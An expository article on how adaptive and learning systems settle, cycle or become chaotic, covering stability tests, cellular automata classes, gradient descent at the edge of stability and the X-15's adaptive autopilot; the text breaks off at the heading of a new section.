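# When learning systems settle, cycle, become chaotic or stay complex, and what decides it

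## Learning as a repeated update, and the ways it can behave in the long run

An adaptive system changes its own settings in response to the results it gets. Examples include a neural network in training, an autopilot that retunes itself in flight, and commuters who try another road after a slow trip. Each acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again. The theory of dynamical systems studies how such repeated updates behave in the long run. The adjustments may shrink until the system stops changing, or the system may cycle through the same states forever or keep moving irregularly within bounds.

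Any such system has a *state* (the numbers that describe it now), some *feedback*, and an *update rule* or *map* that turns the present state into the next one. Take someone adjusting a shower. The state is the water temperature, 30 °C at the start. The feedback is its distance from the 38 °C that the bather wants, and the rule is to turn the tap so that the temperature moves by some multiple $s$ of that distance:

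$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s\,(38 - x_t).$$

The number $s$ is the *step size*, called the learning rate in machine learning. With $s = 0.5$ the temperature runs 30, 34, 36, 37 and approaches 38. With $s = 1.5$ it runs 30, 42, 36, 39, 37.5, overshooting each time but still approaching 38. With $s = 2$ it alternates between 30 and 46 forever, and with $s = 2.5$ it runs 30, 50, 20, 65, moving further from 38 each time. The bather has the same target and reads the thermometer equally well in all four cases, so the different outcomes come only from the step size.

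### Names for long-run behaviour

A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, here 38 °C. The *transient* is what happens before a system reaches its long-run behaviour, and it can be long. An error of 8 degrees takes 7 steps to fall below a tenth of a degree when $s = 0.5$, and 437 steps when $s = 0.01$.

An *attractor* is a state or set of states that nearby starting points approach and then stay near, and its *basin of attraction* contains all the starting points that lead to it. The rule $x \to (3x - x^3)/2$ has attractors at 1 and −1. The state approaches 1 if it starts at 0.1 and −1 if it starts at −0.1, so a small initial difference can have a permanent effect even in a system that always settles. The state 0 is also a fixed point, but it is not an attractor because any small push moves the system away from it.

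The logistic map, $u \to \mu u(1-u)$, is the usual example of cycles and chaos. It began as a model of insect populations. At $\mu = 3.2$, almost every start between 0 and 1 ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799. This is a *limit cycle*, a repeating path that nearby paths approach. The shower at $s = 2$ also repeats, but its cycle depends on the starting temperature, and nearby paths don't approach it. For example, a start at 35 °C gives 35, 41, 35, 41.

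At $\mu = 4$ the same map is chaotic. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, defines *chaos* as bounded motion that never repeats and depends sensitively on where it starts. The rule has no randomness, yet runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach 0.448 and 0.719 after eight steps, and 0.043 and 0.620 after ten.

*Recurrence* means repeatedly returning close to earlier states without settling. A clock hand that jumps 0.618034 of a turn at each step is within 0.09 of a turn of its starting point after 5 steps, 0.06 after 8, 0.03 after 13 and 0.02 after 21. Two hands that start close together stay exactly the same distance apart, so this motion is not chaotic. It is not a limit cycle either, because it does not attract nearby motions.

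A *bifurcation* is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour as a parameter passes a threshold. The logistic map has one at $\mu = 3$. It settles at 0.655 when $\mu = 2.9$ and alternates between two values when $\mu = 3.2$.

### The stability test

Let $x^*$ be a fixed point of a rule $F$, so that $F(x^*) = x^*$, and let the system start a small distance $d_0$ away. Close to $x^*$ a smooth rule is almost a straight line, which gives

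$$F(x^* + d) \approx x^* + F'(x^*)\,d.$$

The next deviation is therefore the current one times $m = F'(x^*)$, the *multiplier*. After $t$ steps the deviation is about $m^t d_0$. It shrinks toward zero if $m$ is between −1 and 1, and grows if $m$ is outside that range. If $m$ is exactly 1 or −1, the straight-line approximation doesn't determine whether the deviation shrinks or grows.

In the shower example, the multiplier is $m = 1 - s$. The bather approaches the target temperature from one side when $s$ is below 1 and overshoots with shrinking errors when $s$ is between 1 and 2. When $s$ is above 2, the errors grow. For the logistic map, the multiplier at the fixed point $1 - 1/\mu$ is $2 - \mu$, which reaches −1 at $\mu = 3$.

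How a fixed point loses its stability depends on where the multiplier leaves the permitted range. When $m$ rises through +1, deviations grow on the side where they began. Often this means that the fixed point is about to vanish. The rule $x \to x + r - x^2$ with $r = 0.04$ has a stable fixed point at 0.2 (multiplier 0.6) and an unstable one at −0.2 (multiplier 1.4). As $r$ falls to zero the two meet and both multipliers reach 1. For negative $r$ there is no fixed point, but the system still slows down where the pair used to be. Farid lists this effect under its usual name, a "ghost". At $r = -0.0001$ the passage takes about 300 steps, and an observer could easily mistake it for rest. In other rules the fixed point survives but becomes unstable, and a neighbouring fixed point becomes stable instead. For example, the logistic population dies out at $\mu = 0.9$ but settles at 0.09 when $\mu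 = 1.1$.

When $m$ falls below −1, every correction overshoots by more than the original error. Nothing limits the swings in the shower example, but if the rule curves in a way that limits them, a cycle of two states appears, which is called *period doubling*. The same test applies to this cycle, using the product of the slopes at its two states as the multiplier. For the logistic map at $\mu = 3.2$ that product is 0.16, so each full round removes 84% of a small deviation. Raising the parameter further can make this cycle double, then the next one, and so on towards chaos.

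When the state has two or more numbers, the update has several multipliers, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives and can be complex. A complex pair rotates a deviation at every step while stretching or shrinking it. The fixed point is stable when all multipliers lie inside the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane.

Such pairs often come from delay. If water takes time to travel through the pipe, the bather may react to the temperature of one step earlier. The deviation $d_t$ then follows $d_{t+1} = d_t - s\,d_{t-1}$, and the multipliers solve $m^2 - m + s = 0$. For $s$ above ¼ they are complex and have size $\sqrt{s}$, so they cross the unit circle at $s = 1$. Without delay, $s = 1$ was the best possible reaction because it reached 38 °C in a single step, but with delay it makes the temperature repeat the cycle 30, 30, 38, 46, 46,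 38 °C forever. Above $s = 1$ the temperature spirals outwards. If the rule limits this growth, the result is usually a closed loop around the old fixed point.

The test takes little computation because it uses only the slopes at one point, so it doesn't show what happens further away. A fixed point can pass with a multiplier well within the stable range and still have a basin too small to be useful. Farid cites the case of a ship rolling in waves. As the waves grow, the basin of safe upright motion erodes into thin fingers, and whether the ship capsizes comes to depend on its exact initial state well before the upright attractor disappears.

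Noise can push a system out of a basin that it would otherwise never leave. The standard physical model is a particle in a well of depth $\Delta U$ under noise of intensity $D$, and its average escape time grows as $e^{\Delta U/D}$. When $\Delta U/D$ is 5, this factor is about 150, and halving the noise raises it to about 22,000. Many learning systems also have no fixed update rule. Training algorithms draw their data at random and change their step size on a schedule, so the test describes only the rule in use at a given step.

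### Measuring sensitivity: the Lyapunov exponent

The multiplier describes deviations near one state. A chaotic system never stays near one state, so the natural extension is to average the stretching along the whole run. For a map of one variable the *Lyapunov exponent* is

$$\Lambda = \lim_{K\to\infty} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ln |F'(x_k)|,$$

where $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ are the states that the run visits. The logarithm turns a product of slopes into a sum. At a stable fixed point $\Lambda$ is simply $\ln|m|$, a negative number, and for the two-state cycle above it is half of $\ln 0.16$, about −0.92. A positive value in a system that stays bounded is the mark of chaos.

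For the logistic map at $\mu = 4$ the exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so small gaps double at each step on average. Eight doublings of 0.001 give 0.256, close to the gap of 0.271 in the example above. An error of size $\delta$ grows to size one in roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda$ steps, which is 20 steps for an error of one millionth. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would add only ten steps. It is harder to estimate the exponent from the record of a running system, without the formula for $F$.

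### Where the fourfold division comes from

The division of long-run behaviour into settling, cycling, chaotic and complex comes from work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding one of a few values. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, ran many rules from random starting rows and compared the patterns. In a family of 32 rules, 9 led to a uniform row, 5 to separate stable or repeating structures and 16 to chaotic patterns. He likened these outcomes to fixed points, limit cycles and chaotic attractors, respectively. The remaining 2 rules, which made up class 4, produced localised structures, some long-lived and some moving.

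He had no counterpart for class 4 in the older theory. He conjectured that its members can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. If so, no general method can predict what such an automaton will do much faster than running it. He called the paper's results tentative and did not offer them as rigorous mathematics. He also noted that an automaton with finitely many cells has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat. This limits the whole scheme, because chaos and complexity on any real computer are, strictly speaking, very long transients and cycles.

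Later work has challenged the boundaries between the classes. Wolfram, in *Four Classes of Behavior*, held that it is almost always quite easy to assign a pattern to its class. *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients* (2020) gives a counterexample, rule 126, which wavers between class 2 and class 3, and finds none of the existing definitions of complexity perfectly suitable. *Computation and Universality* (2013) reports that Karel Culik and Sheng Yu formalized the classes and proved that no general procedure can decide which class an automaton belongs to. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, describes class 4 as containing "the remaining rules". Wolfram's own classification also changed. In 1984 he found no class 4 among the simplest automata, those with two values and nearest neighbours, and thought them too simple for universal computation.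 One of them, rule 110, is now a standard example of class 4 and has been proved capable of universal computation.

The "edge of chaos" hypothesis was an attempt to say where class 4 rules are found. Christopher Langton described each rule by a number λ, which for two-valued automata is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that produce a 1. He proposed that automata capable of complex computation have λ values near the transition from order to chaos. Norman Packard tested this in 1988 by using artificial evolution to breed rules for deciding whether a row starts with more 1s than 0s. His final rules clustered around λ values of 0.23 and 0.83, near the supposed transitions.

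Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, ran an experiment similar to Packard's, with 30 runs of 100 rules over 100 generations. Only 5 of their 3,000 rules fell in the bands near the transitions, compared with about two thirds of Packard's. Their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57. They argued that good rules need λ near one half, wherever the transition to chaos is, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike and a rule whose table favours one of them will misjudge some rows. They could not identify what had produced Packard's result, though they suspected extra sources of randomness in his algorithm. They left open the possibility that someone might yet define the edge of chaos properly. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the wider field, still calls the concept contentious.

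"Complex" is the least well defined of the four labels. It can usefully be described as bounded behaviour with lasting structure that does not settle, repeat or look uniformly irregular. But this description relies on visual judgement, and a system that fits it may only be in a long transient. Recurrence is not a separate class among the four, although learners with opposed interests can produce it.

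### Several learners: games

When two systems adapt to each other, each one's feedback depends on what the other does. A *game* is the standard model of this. It consists of players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for every player at every combination of actions. In a simplified penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right (both from the kicker's point of view). The kicker's payoff is the probability of a goal:

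| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0 | 1 |
| Kicker shoots right | 1 | 0.5 |

The keeper's payoff is minus the same number, so the two payoffs always add up to zero and the game is a *zero-sum game*. For any pair of fixed actions, one player would do better by switching. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. If the keeper dives left one time in three, a shot to the left scores with probability 2/3, and so does a shot to the right (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5). If the kicker shoots left one time in three, the scoring probability is 2/3 whichever way the keeper dives. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*.

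That definition does not imply that learners will get there. Suppose that the players take turns, and each switches to the best reply to the other's last action. If both start on the right, the kicker moves to the left, the keeper follows, the kicker moves back to the right, and the keeper follows again. After four moves they are back where they began, even though each move improved the position of the player who made it.

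### What "converges" can mean

A claim that a learning process converges may refer to its *last iterate* (its current state), the *time average* of all its states so far, or its performance (how well the learner does). The first two differ for the shower at $s = 2$, where the temperature never settles but its average over time is exactly 38 °C. That average doesn't help the bather, who is alternately chilled and scalded.

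In the penalty example with alternating best replies, the last iterate cycles. The time average converges to each player choosing left half of the time, whereas the equilibrium frequency is one third. Over one cycle the kicker scores with probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.625. Shooting right every time against the same dives would have averaged 0.75. The difference of 0.125 per kick is the kicker's *regret*, the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, and it does not shrink as the cycle repeats.

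Performance can also settle while behaviour does not. If a keeper dives left at random exactly one time in three, any sequence of shots chosen without knowing the coming dive scores two thirds of the time in the long run. The kicker can therefore keep changing strategy for ever without changing the long-run scoring rate.

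## Training one network by gradient descent: the effect of the step size

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers for a set of training examples, and the training algorithm changes the weights to lower it. The examples stay the same and no other learner reacts to the network, so this is the simplest place to look for settling, cycling and chaos in a learning system.

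The basic algorithm is *gradient descent*. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slopes of the loss $L$, one for each weight, and every step moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - a\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $a$ is the step size, which most papers write as $\eta$. If each step uses all the examples (*full-batch* training), the update is a deterministic map. Engineers usually compute each step from a small random batch, but most of the theory concerns the full-batch case.

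### The threshold at 2

Take a single weight $w$ and a minimum of the loss at $w^*$. The slope is zero there, so $w^*$ is a fixed point, and its multiplier is

$$m = 1 - a\,L''(w^*).$$

The second derivative $L''$ is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes with $w$. The minimum is stable when the curvature times the step size is between 0 and 2. This product has the same role as $s$ in the shower example.

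With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda$ and multiplier $1 - a\lambda$. The step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is called the *sharpness*. The multipliers are always real numbers, so plain gradient descent cannot spiral around a minimum. It becomes unstable when a multiplier passes −1, where period doubling occurs.

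The limit slows training when curvatures differ a lot. If they are 1 and 100, the step size must be below 0.02. At 0.019, the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 1.9% per step, while the error in the steep direction changes sign and shrinks by 10%. Engineers therefore have a reason to use the largest steps they can. If the loss is exactly quadratic, training diverges at any step size above the limit. For other losses, what happens above the limit depends on how the curvature changes away from the minimum.

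### An exactly solvable example

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works through the loss

$$\ell(x) = \tfrac14 (x^2 - 1)^2,$$

which has minima at 1 and −1 and a hump at 0. It describes a very small deep network, in which two layers each multiply their input by the same weight $x$ and the target output for an input of 1 is 1. The slope is $x(x^2-1)$, so the map is

$$x \to x - a\,x(x^2-1).$$

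The curvature is $3x^2 - 1$, which equals 2 at both minima. The multiplier there is $1 - 2a$, so the minima are stable for $a$ below 1.

| Step size $a$ | Long-run behaviour from a typical start that stays bounded |
|---|---|
| below 0.828 | settles at 1 or −1, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | settles at 1 or −1, but the loss may rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two values on the same side of zero |
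| 1.236 to 1.302 | repeats cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more states |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | mostly chaotic, within one well |
| 1.598 to 2 | mostly chaotic, across both wells |
| above 2 | almost every start diverges |

Even in the stable range, training diverges if it starts too far from zero. At $a = 0.9$, it diverges from any start above 1.795 or below −1.795. From a start at 1.5, the first step overshoots zero and lands at −0.19, and training then settles at −1, even though it started much closer to 1.

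Just above $a = 1$ a cycle replaces each minimum as the attractor. To find the cycle near 1, call its two points $x_-$ and $x_+$ and require that each maps to the other. Adding the two equations and dividing out the common factor gives $x_-^2 - x_-x_+ + x_+^2 = 1$. Subtracting them gives $x_-^2 + x_-x_+ + x_+^2 = 1 + 2/a$. It follows that the product of the points is $1/a$ and their sum is $\sqrt{1+3/a}$, so

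$$x_\pm = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac3a} \pm \sqrt{1-\tfrac1a}\right).$$

At $a = 1.1$ the points are 0.815 and 1.116. The loss alternates between 0.028 and 0.015 and never reaches zero.

The threshold curvature $2/a$ is 1.82 at this step size. The curvature is 0.99 at 0.815, well below the threshold, and 2.74 at 1.116, well above it. A step therefore multiplies a small deviation by −0.09 at the first point and by −2.01 at the second. The product is 0.18, so the cycle is stable even though every other step doubles the error. The average curvature between the two points is exactly $2/a$. If $D$ is the distance between them, steps of that length require a slope of $-D/a$ at the lower point and $D/a$ at the upper one, so the slope changes by $2D/a$ over a distance $D$.

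Hofmann's general formula for the cycle's multiplier is $9 - 2(1+a)^2$. The multiplier reaches −1 at $a = \sqrt5 - 1 \approx 1.236$, where a cycle of four states replaces the original cycle. The period doubles again at 1.288, 1.299 and 1.3016. The gaps between doublings shrink by a factor of about 4.67 each time, as in the logistic map, and the doublings accumulate at 1.3023. Beyond that point the motion is chaotic for many step sizes, with windows in which a stable cycle returns. The motion stays on one side of zero up to $a = 1.598$.

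At $a = 2$ the rule becomes $3x - 2x^3$. Writing $x = \sqrt2\cos\varphi$ turns this into $-\sqrt2\cos 3\varphi$, so each step triples the angle and any small error in it. Starting from 0.5, $x$ goes to 1.25, −0.16, −0.46, −1.19, −0.21 and so on. It moves irregularly between the wells but never leaves the range from −1.414 to 1.414. For larger $a$, $x$ is no longer confined to a fixed range.

The sequence of bifurcations is classical, as Hofmann notes, and earlier work had already applied it to gradient descent. He adds an analysis of deeper chains. With $2n$ equal weights in a row, the minimum is stable for $a$ below $1/n$. As the chain gets very deep, the end of the two-state cycle moves only from 1.236 to 1.252 times that limit, and the accumulation point moves from 1.302 to 1.327 times the limit. These networks are still linear, with one number as input and one as output, and Hofmann does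 not present them as realistic.

### How overshooting can lead to a flatter minimum

If the two layers have different weights $u$ and $v$, the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, and every point on the curve $uv = 1$ is a minimum that fits the example perfectly. These minima differ in curvature. The curvature perpendicular to the curve is $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 at $u = v = 1$ and larger where the weights are unequal.

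Let $\Delta = u^2 - v^2$ measure the imbalance and $r = uv - 1$ the current error. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance to exactly

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 - a^2 r_t^2)\,\Delta_t.$$

With infinitely small steps the imbalance would never change, and the starting point would determine which minimum the network reaches. With finite steps, moderate errors shrink the imbalance. Farid ran this model with $a = 0.95$ from a start near $(1.6,\ 0.4)$, where the curvature across the valley was 2.74, above the threshold of 2.11. The loss jumped from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps and then decayed. By the formula above, three steps cut the size of the imbalance from about 2.4 to about 0.2. The run settled where the curvature was 2.01, just inside the stable range. When an unstable start moves the weights into a flatter region in this way, it is called a *catapult*. Farid says it is an open question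 whether the sudden loss spikes in the training of large language models have the same cause.

### The edge of stability in real networks

In the examples so far, the experimenter raises the step size while the curvature at the minimum stays the same, but in real networks the curvature changes during training. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that, in full-batch training with a constant step size, the sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold $2/a$ and then stays near that value. From then on the loss oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches. They found this across architectures, datasets and loss functions and named it the *edge of stability*. The rise before it is called *progressive sharpening*.

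Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why the curvature should end up at this particular value. His argument begins with an exact expression for the change in loss over one step. If $d_k$ is the step and $r_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

$$L(\theta_{k+1}) - L(\theta_k) = -\frac{\|d_k\|^2}{2}\left(\frac{2}{a} - r_k\right).$$

The loss falls when the curvature along the step is below $2/a$ and rises when it is above. Summing over $K$ steps and dividing by the total squared step length $E_K$ gives

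$$\text{average of } r_k = \frac{2}{a} - \frac{2\,(L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_K))}{E_K},$$

where longer steps count for more in the average. Suppose that $a = 0.02$, so that the threshold is 100, and that the loss falls by 2 in total. Once the squared step lengths add up to 4, the average curvature along the path must be 99. If the weights keep moving indefinitely and the loss stays bounded, the average tends to the threshold itself.

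This holds for any smooth loss that is bounded below, including those of large networks, but only if the weights keep moving. In the quartic example at $a = 0.5$, the weight settles at a minimum with curvature 2, half the threshold, because the steps shrink so fast that their total squared length stays finite. Litman's result therefore explains where the curvature must be in a run that does not settle, but not why networks sharpen until they reach that condition. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) describes the cause of progressive sharpening as unresolved.

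The continued progress of training has a clearer explanation. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, separates the motion into a fast bounce along one steep direction and a slow drift of the midpoint. Let $c$ be the midpoint, $b$ half the length of the bounce and $\kappa$ the curvature along it. Two consecutive steps start from opposite ends, so the large parts of their gradients nearly cancel. What moves the midpoint is the average gradient at the two ends,

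$$\nabla L(c) + \frac{b^2}{2}\,\nabla\kappa(c) + \ldots$$

The first term lowers the loss as in ordinary gradient descent. The second pushes the weights towards lower curvature, and its strength grows with the square of the bounce. While the sharpness is above $2/a$, the bounce grows until this push brings the sharpness down. Once the sharpness is below $2/a$, the bounce dies away and progressive sharpening resumes. Damian and colleagues had identified this feedback in 2023 and called it *self-stabilisation*.

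Marion turned the idea into three coupled equations for the midpoint, direction and size of the bounce. The equations reproduced the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness of a transformer trained to classify images. He presents the derivation as intuitive and says it does not apply to every loss. On a quadratic loss, for example, the curvature is the same everywhere, so nothing pushes the weights back.

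Gan proves that when the step size is exactly at the threshold, weights that start close enough to a valley of minima eventually converge to a minimum. On the way, they approach a two-state oscillation across the valley while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. The proof also requires that every minimum has a single steepest direction, that the higher derivatives of the loss limit the oscillation, and that the sharpness changes along the valley. Gan cites evidence that practical networks meet the condition on higher derivatives, but has no theory of why they should.

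Measurements on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cast doubt on the assumption of a single steepest direction. Farid trained a one-block transformer on artificial sequences, using 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4 for each of three combinations of data and initial weights. In each set, training succeeded at 48 step sizes, and none of these runs settled at a fixed point. At the smallest step sizes, the loss fell slowly while alternating almost perfectly above and below its trend. At larger ones, the oscillation became irregular. Farid does not claim to have seen a full series of period doublings, because the drift in the loss hides any period longer than two.

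In 26 of the successful runs he then computed the six largest curvatures at consecutive steps. Each time, between two and six of them exceeded $2/a$, and the largest was 5% to 14% above it, but the curvature averaged along the step equalled $2/a$ to within 0.2%, as Litman's formula requires. The steepest direction at one step was almost perpendicular to that at the next. The oscillation in this network thus involves a group of steep directions that take turns being the steepest, which the one-direction models do not describe. These runs also show that a sharpness somewhat above $2/a$ is not by itself a sign that training will diverge.

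### Fractal boundaries between success and failure

Sohl-Dickstein reported in 2024, from experiments, that the boundary between step sizes that train a network and those that do not can be *fractal*, with ever finer detail at smaller scales. Farid's results are consistent with this, although 56 step sizes are too few to establish it. In one of his three sets, training diverged at a step size of 1.68 and succeeded at 2.47. Repeatedly halving the interval between a step size that works and one that fails may therefore not find the largest usable step size, because that method assumes a single boundary.

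Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove related results for the starting weights. They study the two-weight loss above and its extension to vectors and matrices. For a target of 1, almost every start $(u, v)$ leads to a minimum when the step size is below

$$a^* = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{8}{N + \sqrt{N^2 - 16\,(uv-1)}}\right\}, \qquad N = u^2 + v^2,$$

and does not when it is above. A start at $(3, 1)$ gives $a^* \approx 0.44$. For equal weights the formula agrees with the limits of the basin in Hofmann's example.

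The boundary in this problem is smooth, so one can predict whether a run will succeed, but not which minimum it will reach from a start near the boundary. Every neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains some starts that lead to nearly balanced minima, others that lead to minima with arbitrarily unequal weights, and a few that lead to the saddle point at zero. Large steps can therefore move the weights to flatter minima, as in the catapult example, but there is no such simple tendency close to the critical step size. When Liang and Montúfar draw starts at random from a tiny region at the boundary, the sharpness of the resulting minima covers every possible value below $2/a$.

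If the loss also includes a penalty on large weights, as is common in practice, the boundary between convergence and divergence becomes fractal too. The curve that describes its shape has an estimated dimension of 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. The boundary contains smaller copies of itself because the update map folds the space of weights over itself and covers some regions several times. The proofs cover matrix factorisation, and for general matrices they apply only to certain kinds of starting weights. For deep networks, the evidence for this chaos is experimental.

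### Does brief chaos help training?

A training run can be sensitive to its initial weights for a while and still settle later. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, argue that this temporary sensitivity speeds up learning. They trained networks with 64 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training images at every step. For each network, they also trained copies whose initial weights differed from the original's by at most a hundred-millionth. With a step size of 10, the distance between the copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off.

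They repeated this from 50 starting points at each of a range of step sizes. No start showed exponential separation at small step sizes, but nearly all did at large ones, and the change occurred between step sizes of about 1 and 10. Training took the fewest steps to reach 90% accuracy on new images at a step size near 7.5, by which point almost every start showed exponential separation. The pattern also appeared with other datasets and types of network.

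This shows that fast learning and sensitivity occur at similar step sizes, but not that one causes the other. A larger step also moves the weights further per update, which could shorten training without chaos, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Exponential growth over 30 steps also doesn't establish chaos in the strict sense, which concerns motion that continues indefinitely. Jiménez-González and colleagues see their result as a possible demonstration of Langton's edge-of-chaos hypothesis, but that hypothesis concerns computation in cellular automata, and a minimum in training time doesn't test it.

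### Mini-batches, Adam and step-size schedules

When each step uses a random batch of examples, the network has no exact fixed point or cycle unless all batches give the same update. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) cites Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that, in mini-batch training, the sharpness of the full loss stays below the threshold, while a measure of sharpness computed on the batches sits at it. Low full-batch sharpness therefore does not prove that a mini-batch run is far from the edge.

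Hofmann adds randomness to the two-weight model by letting the target fluctuate around 1 with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without noise and with $a$ below 1, the error decays to zero and the imbalance between the weights stops changing. Noise keeps the error from dying out, and the imbalance keeps shrinking at an average rate of about $a^2\sigma^2/(1-a)$ per step. For $a = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 0.5% per step, which halves the imbalance in about 140 steps. Unlike this noise, mini-batch noise vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly. Noise also blurs the fine structure above the threshold. The noise level that hides each further period doubling is about 6.6 times lower than for the previous one, so only the first few are likely to be visible in a noisy run.

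Most large networks are trained with optimisers that modify the gradient before using it. *Momentum* replaces the gradient with a running average that keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its previous value at each step. This raises the limit on step size times curvature from 2 to $2(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 38 for the common choice $\beta = 0.9$. It also makes the multipliers complex over most of the stable range, so deviations oscillate as they shrink, but the minimum still loses stability when a multiplier passes through −1. *Adam* combines momentum with a separate scaling for each weight, based on the size of its recent gradients. At $\beta = 0.9$ its limit is also 38, but this applies to step size times the curvature after rescaling, so comparing the ordinary sharpness with $2/a$ gives a wrong estimate of how close an Adam run is to instability.

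The rescaling can also keep an unstable run bounded. In *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026) study RMSProp, which rescales like Adam but has no momentum. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges above its threshold, but they prove that every RMSProp run on such a loss ends up within a distance of the minimum proportional to the step size. Large gradients increase the divisor, which reduces the next steps. Inside that region they find two-state cycles, closed loops and chaos, depending on the parameters. The threshold for RMSProp is $2\epsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a curvature of 1, the minimum is unstable for any step size above 0.00000002. At ordinary constant step sizes, RMSProp on such a loss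 therefore stays near the minimum but cannot settle there.

A *schedule* that lowers the step size during training addresses this, because the region that confines the run shrinks in proportion to the step size. In the quartic example, a run that alternates between 0.815 and 1.116 at $a = 1.1$ settles at 1 when the step size drops to 0.9. In a real network, a smaller step size also raises the threshold $2/a$, so the sharpness may start to climb again.

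When the step size or the sharpness changes gradually, the instability can appear late. Itin analysed a minimum under momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ whose sharpness rises slowly through the threshold. While the minimum is stable, the weights' deviations from it shrink to almost nothing, and they need time to grow back once the minimum becomes unstable. If the sharpness starts at half the threshold, the weights visibly leave the minimum only when the sharpness is 8% above the threshold. If it starts at a tenth of the threshold, they leave at 12% above. Itin also controlled the rise in sharpness in a network, and its behaviour matched the theory. Added noise shortened the delay.

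## The adaptive autopilot of the X-15 and its fatal flight of 1967

In full-batch training, networks end up near their stability threshold without anyone aiming for it. From 1959, engineers at Minneapolis-Honeywell developed an autopilot, the MH-96, that was designed to find its stability threshold. It flew on the third X-15, one of three rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force used for hypersonic research. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal aerospace accident up to 2014 involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

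### Why the gain had to change

A controller's *gain* is the strength of its reaction to an error, like the step size in the shower example. The X-15 pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation, and the MH-96 moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference between the desired and the measured rate. For a single axis, a simplified version is

$$\dot q = L\,\delta, \qquad \delta = K\,(q_m - q),$$

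where $q$ is the measured rate, $q_m$ the desired rate, $\delta$ the angle of the surface and $K$ the gain. $L$ is the control effectiveness, the angular acceleration that one degree of deflection produces. The error shrinks with a time constant of $1/(KL)$, so the aircraft responds in the same way everywhere if $K$ rises whenever $L$ falls.

$L$ varied enormously during an X-15 flight, because the aircraft climbed out of the atmosphere and came back. A controller can measure speed and air pressure and look up a gain for each condition, but this requires good aerodynamic data in advance. An adaptive controller instead finds the gain from the behaviour of the control loop. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the Air Force had already tried the idea on F-94 and F-101 jets, but their flight conditions varied too little to test it fully.

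### How the MH-96 found its gain

A higher gain is always better in the simplified equations, but real control surfaces respond late, so the loop oscillates above some critical value of $KL$, like the shower with a delay. The critical gain is therefore inversely proportional to $L$, as the desired gain should be. The MH-96 raised its gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. Its designers chose a frequency for this oscillation above the aircraft's natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which the aircraft's structure vibrated.

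Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the circuit. A filter passed only signals near the chosen frequency, and the circuit compared their amplitude $A$ with a fixed reference $A_{\text{ref}}$. Motors then adjusted the gain, roughly according to

$$\dot K = c\,(A_{\text{ref}} - A),$$

with $c$ a positive constant. This slower loop comes to rest at $A = A_{\text{ref}}$, where the faster loop has a small, permanent limit cycle. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, describe the system as working "at the cusp of dynamic instability".

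The method depends on $A$ being a good measure of how close the loop is to instability. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all had some energy in the filter's range, and they pushed the gain below its critical value. But the mechanical linkage had some slack, so small oscillations did not reach the surfaces and the gain drifted too high. Large, slow signals could also drive the electronics to their output limit and mask the small oscillation that normally held the gain down, so the gain rose past the critical value. Thompson and Welsh say that the gain was usually away from its critical value, though only extreme deviations mattered.

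### The record of 65 flights

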